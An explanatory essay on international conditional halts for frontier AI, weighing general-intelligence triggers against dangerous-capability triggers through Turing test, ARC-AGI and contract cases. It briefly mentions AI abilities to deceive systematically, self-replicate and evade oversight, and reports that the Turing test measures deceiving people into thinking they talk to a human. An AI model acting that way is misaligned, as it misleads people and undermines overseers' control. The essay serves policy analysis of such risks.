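# Halting AI on dangerous capabilities or on general intelligence: what the record of passed tests shows

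## Two kinds of trigger and the argument from passed tests

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them by using thousands of specialized chips to adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, then train it further to act as an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements to limit the development of these systems. They fear that people will use them to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or that humans will lose control of them. Some drafts would cap training immediately. Others, called *conditional halts*, would let training continue until a stated condition, the *trigger*, is met, and then stop it. The trigger "fires" when the people with authority to decide judge that the condition holds.

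*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need close oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit the model and the developer's security and management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Auditors from rival states would have to agree, from the same evidence, on which risks are unacceptable, when a pause may set one side back far more than the other.

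A trigger can fail in two ways. In a *miss*, harm occurs before any halt has begun. In a *false alarm*, the halt stops work that posed no serious danger, and the benefits of that work are lost. Some wordings guarantee a miss. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on LessWrong, a forum focused on AI risk, a lawyer objects to bans that define their target as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, so the law must prohibit measurable precursors.

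In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) writes that a good condition for loosening a limit already in force should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real level of risk, and verifiable, meaning that there is no doubt about whether it holds. The same requirements apply to a condition that would start a limit. Finke expects the two to trade off, since the developments that matter most, such as progress in safety research, are hard to establish beyond dispute. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards satisfying a condition whether or not doing so serves its purpose. If the condition would trigger a limit, the same companies would have reason to stay just short of it.

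### One clause of each kind

A *generality trigger* depends on how broadly capable a system is. An example clause might read: "The parties shall stop training any system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." This wording adapts the 2018 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system as capable as humans across a wide range of mental tasks. A stricter clause could name *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all mental tasks.

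A *dangerous-capability trigger* depends on one named hazard. An example clause might read: "The parties shall stop training any system that can guide a person without expertise through making a biological weapon about as well as a human specialist could." To apply it, somebody has to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the AI system than with the tools they already had. Another commonly named hazard is *research automation*, in which AI does the work of AI researchers, which could speed up the building of stronger AI.

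### Why computation serves only as a first filter

Most proposals begin with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than with either clause. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The European rule is in force, but the US government has revoked the order (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*).

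Compute has practical advantages that tests of intelligence or danger lack. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that an outside party, such as a company renting out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. This makes a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally ends up with a weaker model.

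Heim and Koessler nonetheless treat compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in roughly two years. Refinements after the main training run can improve capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, according to figures Heim and Koessler cite. Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. Ansari estimates that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way.

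Proposed compute thresholds vary widely because so little is known about where danger begins. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds for international agreements running from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Most specialists therefore give compute a modest role. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the typical view that a compute threshold may be used to single out models for closer scrutiny, but should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

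### The argument in premises

The argument for making that something a named hazard runs as follows.

1. Machines keep meeting the markers that people propose for general intelligence.
2. Each time, experts disagree about what the result shows.
3. A conditional halt works only if its parties agree that its condition holds.
4. Parties can agree more easily that a system poses a named hazard than that it is generally intelligent.
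5. So a conditional halt should depend on named hazards.

The first two premises rest on a record that goes back at least to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Language models have now passed that test. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a more recent example in *AGI is not a milestone*. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick called the model a "jagged" AGI, very strong at some tasks and weak at others. Other observers thought the improvement marginal. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this disagreement with the Manhattan Project, whose success nobody could doubt once the bomb went off. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI is not an event policymakers can act on.

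Requiring agreement before a halt (premise 3) is close to Finke's demand for verifiability, and few would dispute it. The argument depends more on the claim that hazards are easier to agree on. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI, defend that claim. They describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. But the campaign endorses no particular line, and many of its examples restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to a machine. Agreement on those examples is some evidence that states can share a prohibition, but weaker evidence that they could agree that a model in training had become dangerous.

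The lawyer on LessWrong makes the same case from arms control. Nuclear treaties relied on quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, rather than prohibiting weapons that might end humanity. The lawyer wants equivalents for AI and suggests, as illustrations, the ability to replicate without human help, to acquire resources at scale and to deceive systematically. These abilities don't fit neatly into either kind of trigger, because they are specific enough to test, yet any broadly capable agent might have them.

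### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the most developed list of the period. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) sets out "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model gains a specified capability must have specified safeguards in place or else delay deployment or development. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and that he has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

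Karnofsky lists a capability only if it meets several criteria. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and the safeguards must be hard to put in place, since developers could adopt easy ones early. It must create a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. It must also be something that might emerge fairly soon, and its description must be clear enough to guide what he calls a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run.

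| Tripwire capability | Karnofsky's idea for a demanding test |
|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the AI's help |
| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programs to the level of a top expert team as of 2023 | People with second-tier expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take top-tier expertise |
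| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use AI to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber operators attempt difficult attacks on partners who have consented |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Security researchers work with the model, and evaluators see whether their rate of discovery rises |
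| Doing all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | The AI attempts tasks drawn from researchers' real work, and developers watch for acceleration |

Several entries depend on words like "dramatically", for which Karnofsky gives only illustrative figures. His commitments require less than a conditional halt between states would, because work may resume once the safeguards are ready, or never stop if they are ready in time. He supports premise 4 to the extent that he thinks people can specify and test for hazards of this kind, but he does not claim that a list of them is enough.

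Narayanan and Kapoor support the argument even less than their title suggests. They doubt that any capability threshold, general or specific, marks the point where humans lose control, because they think an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do. They make one partial exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They want early warning of it in case they are wrong about it, and they note that definitions of AGI do not capture it.

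### The reply about unlisted routes

A list of hazards covers only what its drafters thought of. Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every scenario in which AI might cause harm, or every capability that would make one possible. Even a perfect test for each listed hazard would measure nothing outside the list. A system that is good at planning, persuading people and coordinating many copies of itself might do great damage by combining abilities none of which crosses a listed threshold. It might also invent a weapon that nobody had conceived of when the list was drafted, so the drafters could not have written a test for it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, expect superintelligence to open up entirely new classes of technology.

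A trigger that depends on test results can fire only after training has produced the dangerous system, because evaluators need a model to test. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments must act before anyone trains such a system. Once such a system exists, they say, controls would have to cover every use of it as well as training. A model able to automate AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would undo the effect of limits on hardware.

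A list of dangerous capabilities may also influence how developers build models. A company could remove biological knowledge from a model, pass the biology test, and go on raising the model's general ability. If the worst outcome is extinction, missing one real danger is worse than raising many false alarms, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. On this view, broad ability is itself the hazard, and a halt that ignores it will tend to fail in the case that matters most.

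Defenders of this reply still need to explain how the parties would agree on whether a system is generally intelligent. If states argue over that for two years while training continues, the trigger has also failed. Scher and colleagues do not rely on such a judgement. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but because nobody can forecast that, they use compute as "an available proxy". They would immediately prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the level that developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Inspectors would not have to argue about intelligence, but the cap would apply from the start, whereas others propose a halt only if a condition is met.

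Karnofsky allows for this objection. He says that his list is not exhaustive and suggests further tripwires for general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight, which could bring risks that are hard to predict. He also treats success at AI research as an early indicator of broader problem-solving ability, so his sixth tripwire partly serves as a generality trigger.

### Why experts disagree after a pass

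Whether the record of disagreement supports the recommendation about triggers depends on why the experts disagreed, and at least three explanations fit the record.

The markers may have been poor proxies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the Turing test as an attempt to use behavior as a stand-in for humanlike inner workings, and observe that developers end up building systems that pass such tests without them. The cognitive scientist Marcus argues similarly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI is already here mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. If poor proxies are the problem, the remedy is to test more directly for what matters, which is easier to do for hazards. Scholefield and colleagues relay the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that a randomized controlled trial of whether nonexperts could make a biological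 weapon might produce the kind of result that would persuade policymakers to pause. A comparable trial for general intelligence is hard to imagine. But hazard tests can also be poor proxies, since, as Righetti notes, a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice build anything.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement is that passing the Turing test obliged no one to act, so no one had to settle what it meant. Courts routinely give vague terms a working meaning because they must reach a ruling. The lawyer on LessWrong thinks this comparison is too reassuring, since society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial and might not survive a wrong decision about AI. Still, if missing commitments explain the disagreement, a trigger needs a judge, a procedure and a consequence, and a generality trigger could have all three. A post on the Effective Altruism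 Forum, *An ‘AGI Emergency Eject Criteria’ consensus could be really useful*, calls for researchers to agree in advance on which properties of an AI system would justify a complete halt. One commenter predicted that many researchers would answer that no property would.

People may also redefine a marker once they have a lot to lose by acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe enormous incentives for companies to declare some near-future system to be AGI. If that declaration triggered a halt, companies would instead have an incentive to deny that they had built AGI. They would lose just as much from a halt triggered by a dangerous capability, so they would have the same incentive to deny that one had been reached, and terms such as "significant" uplift would leave them plenty of room to do so. Precise numbers might be harder to redefine, as the lawyer hopes, but the post contains no AI equivalent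 of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Only the poor-proxy explanation clearly favors a halt triggered by dangerous capabilities over one triggered by general intelligence. If the problem is missing commitments or convenient redefinition, both kinds of halt could run into the same disputes, and the choice between them would depend on other matters, mainly how much each leaves uncovered.

### Four questions for each case

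Seven cases are relevant to the dispute: the Turing test and the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, counted as one case; a clause about AGI in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft; company thresholds for help with biological weapons; company thresholds for automating AI research; dangers that arise in ways nobody listed; proposals to limit how well a model may predict text; and draft bans and treaties. The same four questions apply to each.

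1. Did anyone define the marker beforehand? A definition written after the result gives people room to fit it to the conclusion they prefer.
2. Did people agree that a system had met it? If experts dispute hazard thresholds as much as they dispute tests of intelligence, premise 4 fails.
3. Did anything follow? Where a contract or a company policy attached a consequence to the marker, it becomes possible to see whether the commitment settled the argument or gave people a reason to reopen it.
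4. What did it miss? The reply predicts harm, or near misses, from abilities that no clause named. A generality marker can miss as well, if a system becomes dangerous in one respect while falling well short of humans in others.

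## The Turing test and ARC-AGI

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. Turing reasoned that if interrogators cannot tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He meant the game as a broad measure, since a conversation can cover almost any subject. He suggested five minutes of questioning, but he didn't specify whether the interrogators should be laypeople or experts, or what incentive they should have to answer correctly.

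### The 2025 experiment

Researchers had already tried language models on a simpler version, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. Interrogators judged GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to be human 54% of the time. Turing's three-party game is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Participants took turns as interrogator and human witness over eight rounds. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions the researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. They preregistered their hypotheses.

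They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators could reliably spot a weak machine. If they were guessing at random, every machine would score about 50%, so without this check a score near 50% would not show that a machine could pass as human.

Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a relaxed, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who types very short replies, uses some slang and doesn't claim to know much. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

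| System and prompt | Interrogator chose the machine | Interrogator chose the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it competed against, among both students and online workers, while Llama won 45% of its games among students and 65% among online workers. Without the persona, both models scored significantly below chance with students but not with online workers. Passing therefore depended heavily on a page of instructions about how to sound like a teenager. Jones and Bergen don't think this weakens the result, since a developer could train a model to behave that way by default.

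The interrogators' methods raise more doubt about what the test measured. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style to explain their verdicts. Not knowing an answer was one of the more reliable signs of a human, because people expected an AI to know it. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, and that no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent. They also point out that the game directly measures the ability to deceive people into believing they are talking to a person, which would be useful for fraud and manipulation.

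### The *Nature* Comment and the replies

In February 2026, four academics at American universities drew a much stronger conclusion from results like these. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and argue that the answer matters for policy. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist.

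Chen and colleagues use several levels of evidence instead of a single test, as Johnson explains in a summary for the University of California. The first level, that of the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman performance, which requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence does not require the third, since hardly any humans reach it.

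AI has since produced evidence for the superhuman level too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow under an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude. Mathematicians had failed to solve either problem for generations.

One published reply rejects the Comment's method, objecting that Chen and colleagues treat a human and a language model as black boxes and compare only their outputs. The reply argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which people derive the concept of intelligence, whereas engineers build language models and know the principle on which they operate. Someone who holds this view could accept every test result in the Comment and still deny its conclusion, so further tests would not settle the disagreement. A conditional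 halt does not require settling it, because the harm a system can do depends on its behavior.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a problem that would matter more to people drafting a treaty. Its writer thinks the Comment asks the wrong question, and notes that it switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". AGI has other meanings, including OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work. A government could agree with Chen and colleagues that current models are generally intelligent and still deny that a clause about AGI had been triggered.

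### ARC-AGI and what it tries to isolate

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to avoid rewarding knowledge or fluent conversation. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A model that has read millions of chess games may play well yet be unable to learn an unfamiliar game quickly, so Chollet wanted problems for which prior study would help little.

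An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids, each pair showing an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. In a simple puzzle, the inputs might contain green shapes on a black background, some of them closed loops and some open squiggles. In each output, the space inside the closed loops has turned yellow and nothing else has changed. The solver then has to produce the right output for a new input, after working out from a handful of examples that the rule depends on whether a shape is closed, not on its size or position.

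The puzzles require only elementary geometry and what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that a shape is an object. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the official test set private so that developers cannot train on the answers.

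For several years the design worked as Chollet intended. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although it was far larger and more capable in most other respects. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%.

### o3 and the successor tests

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the public leaderboard's spending limit, and 87.5% when OpenAI gave it about 172 times as much computation. The contest's grand prize required 85%, though only an efficient, open-source system could win it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. By his criterion, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer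 devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The foundation has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore to work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then win. To get a full score, a system must do all this in no more moves than a typical person needs.

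| Test | Early score | Best score by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, winner of the 2020 contest | 98.5%, shared by several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26%, best frontier model at launch | 100%, GPT-6.2 with OpenAI's own memory features; 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup |

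Most of the current scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and Faisal gives the standard-setup figure.

AI passed ARC-AGI-3 much faster than it had passed the earlier versions. ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on 2 September, less than six months after the test came out.

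Part of that rise came from the software around the model, called a harness, which passes it each game state and determines what it remembers. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, with both settings on, solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

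Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with OpenAI's features, the model used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it acknowledges that Astra surpassed human parity by this measure. It still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, which no model has yet done.

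ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

### A graded scale

Some researchers would replace the single pass mark with a scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. The paper divides human ability into ten components from a standard theory in psychology and gives each a weight of 10%. A model's score is the sum of its results, so 100% means it has reached the level of a well-educated adult in every component.

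On the AGI scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those are the newest scores on the project's site, although OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Hendrycks and colleagues say that storing new long-term memories is an especially severe weakness. They call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", and with their scale they attempt to fix its definition by listing its components before any system has them all.

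The scale shows a model's progress before it reaches the threshold, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. But the total doesn't show which abilities a model lacks. A model with full marks in nine components and none in long-term memory would score 90%, the same as a model that scored 90% in every component, though the two might pose very different risks. The total also depends on which components the researchers chose and how they weighted them, unlike pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

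### Who says that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the most prominent person to say so. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority notes that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI.

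The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, says that Astra meets the definition of AGI that Forrester published 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves some credit for committing to a definition beforehand and refusing to revise it afterwards. But the definition describes the first of four stages, in which a system is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, and many people would not call such a system general.

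Those who deny that AGI has arrived give different reasons. Marcus thinks that benchmark scores overstate flexibility in the real world. The ARC Prize Foundation regards its own tests as too limited to prove that AGI has arrived. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says that frontier models are weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company, and that they could not finish a children's Pokémon game. The Pokémon example is now out of date, since OpenAI had reported by July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI also reported that the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, which weakens Todd's point about research.

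Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, considers AGI a term of hype. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the Turing test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposes a replacement, the "Turing-AGI Test".

Brockman's announcement that AGI had arrived did not oblige governments to act. The term had once carried legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but no comparable public rule applied to the launch. The US government had reviewed Astra beforehand and, by Brockman's account, asked for no changes. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that this review is voluntary and expressly gives the government no power to approve or block a release. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

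Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the kind of specific marker that advocates of dangerous-capability triggers prefer. OpenAI released it despite this finding and the broader claim about AGI, with stronger protection against attempts to bypass its safeguards.

### Moved goalposts and faulty tests

Chen and colleagues accuse skeptics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", saying they retreat to a new objection after each success. One can check this charge by comparing what skeptics said before and after a machine passed a test. Another complaint, that the tests never measured general intelligence, could be right even if every skeptic had changed position.

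Critics who argued in 2025 that human judges are too easily fooled for the Turing test to be meaningful were being consistent. Jones and Bergen cite papers making that objection as early as 1964, decades before any machine passed. Their experiment also gave the objection some support, as interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person in 23% of games. However, Jones and Bergen found that many did so because ELIZA seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, not because they thought it was clever.

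Chollet's record is more mixed. He had said repeatedly before o3's result that ARC-AGI was no "acid test" for AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation announced in advance that ARC-AGI-3 would not be one either. The foundation also describes the gap its tests measure as "definitionally a moving target", so it is open about replacing each test as models catch up. But its publicity encouraged people to expect more. It calls ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. The Decoder reported that the project team, previewing ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, wrote that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI".

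These statements are consistent if the tests can show only that AGI is absent. A system that fails puzzles any adult can solve is not generally intelligent, but one that solves them may still lack something else that general intelligence requires. Using such tests is sensible in research, but ARC-AGI is unsuitable as a trigger for a halt because the parties need to know when AGI is present.

ARC-AGI-4 may make it harder for Chollet to stay consistent. His 2024 criterion concerned tasks that are easy for ordinary people, and inventing new ideas is not easy for most people. If the new test is hard for them as well as for machines, it will no longer measure the gap he described. For now, under the standard harness, there are still tasks that people complete and machines do not.

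Evidence also suggests that the earlier ARC tests stopped measuring what Chollet intended. The foundation believes developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on many ARC-like puzzles. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. After that, even an unseen test puzzle resembles something the model has practiced. During one official test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code.

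The claim that the markers were poor proxies has good support for the Turing test and some for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The charge of convenient redefinition is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest, at least against these critics. Direct tests for hazards would have the same problem with harnesses, since a model's score on a hacking or biology test also depends on the tools and memory that evaluators give it.

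### What a halt would have done on the day

If a treaty had required a halt once any system passed the Turing test, the date of the halt would have depended on the version of the test. GPT-4's 54% in the two-party game might have triggered it before 2025. The three-party result came in March 2025 and only with the persona prompt, so developers could have argued that their models, as sold, did not pass.

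By then a halt would have been too late for Llama 3.1, because Meta had already published its weights and anyone could run a copy. It would also have stopped AI development when models could imitate a teenager for five minutes but could not do most of the work they can do in late 2026. Most observers would have seen it as a false alarm. The trigger could also have missed a dangerous system, since GPT-4o, though much more capable than ELIZA, did no better at passing for human. A model could become an expert hacker while still sounding like a chatbot. The test would make more sense as a dangerous-capability trigger for impersonation, which is close to what it measures.

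If a treaty had required a halt once an AI scored 85% on ARC-AGI-1, its members would have had to decide on 20 December 2024 whether o3 had passed. It scored above 85% only with a computing budget that exceeded the leaderboard's spending limit, at about $4,560 per puzzle, when a person could be hired for about $5. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and the company later confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The treaty would have needed rules on cost, training data and which version counted, written before anyone knew that they would matter.

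If the trigger had fired anyway, it would have stopped development just as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to advance. The foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint their arrival, and it credits reasoning models with the later success of AI coding agents. o3 posed no obvious catastrophic danger, so a halt would have looked premature. But the same line of work led within 21 months to a model at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. People who think that later models are too dangerous to build could reasonably call this an early warning, and it is the best evidence in these cases for a generality trigger. A halt would also have prevented everything useful that reasoning models have done since.

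For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation defined success in advance as matching human efficiency on games the system had not seen. A halt tied to that standard would have taken effect on 2 September 2026 if the treaty allowed a developer's own memory features. If the treaty required the standard harness, the halt would still not have taken effect by December. The quick rise from 7.78% to 99.95% would also have been difficult for inspectors. The highest score on ARC Prize's results page before 2 September was 30.16%, which Claude Opus 5 reached on 24 July, so inspectors who planned to start preparing when a model reached 50% would have had no notice.

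A halt based on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale would have required someone to score each new model promptly and the parties to choose a threshold. A threshold of 50% would have stopped GPT-5, which few people regarded as a catastrophic threat. If the threshold were 100%, a system could exceed every human at hacking or designing pathogens without triggering the halt, as long as its long-term memory stayed poor.

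## The AGI clause in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract

The tests in the previous case obliged nobody to do anything, but a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, attached a binding consequence to AGI. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose some or all of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause would not have stopped anyone from training a model, but billions of dollars came to depend on the definition of AGI.

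### The 2019 terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, it received in return a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, had just set up a company that could raise money from investors. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts from that announcement.

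The contract was private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in almost the same words.

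The companies had therefore defined the marker beforehand, but loosely. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary written before the clause ended, lists some of the gaps. The wording does not specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether its abilities count if the law keeps it out of real workplaces. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define.

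OpenAI alone would decide whether it had reached AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company's explanation that its board "determines when we've attained AGI", and that Microsoft's license excludes any such system. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep technology that might change the world out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. People reportedly laughed at the clause in 2019, and Microsoft probably seemed to be giving up little by accepting it.

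### A definition in dollars

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI", according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the news site The Information. OpenAI had promised its investors returns up to a fixed maximum. Its board could declare Sufficient AGI if it determined that OpenAI's AI could earn that maximum, which for Microsoft was then $92 billion. The AI didn't need to have earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for working out whether it could.

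The Information had described the terms differently in December 2024. The passage that Willison quotes puts the total at about $100 billion and says OpenAI will have achieved AGI *only* when its systems can generate that amount. By that account, the 2023 terms made AGI harder to declare, whereas the later report implies that they gave OpenAI a second way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) supports the $92 billion figure, reporting that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, contain the same target.

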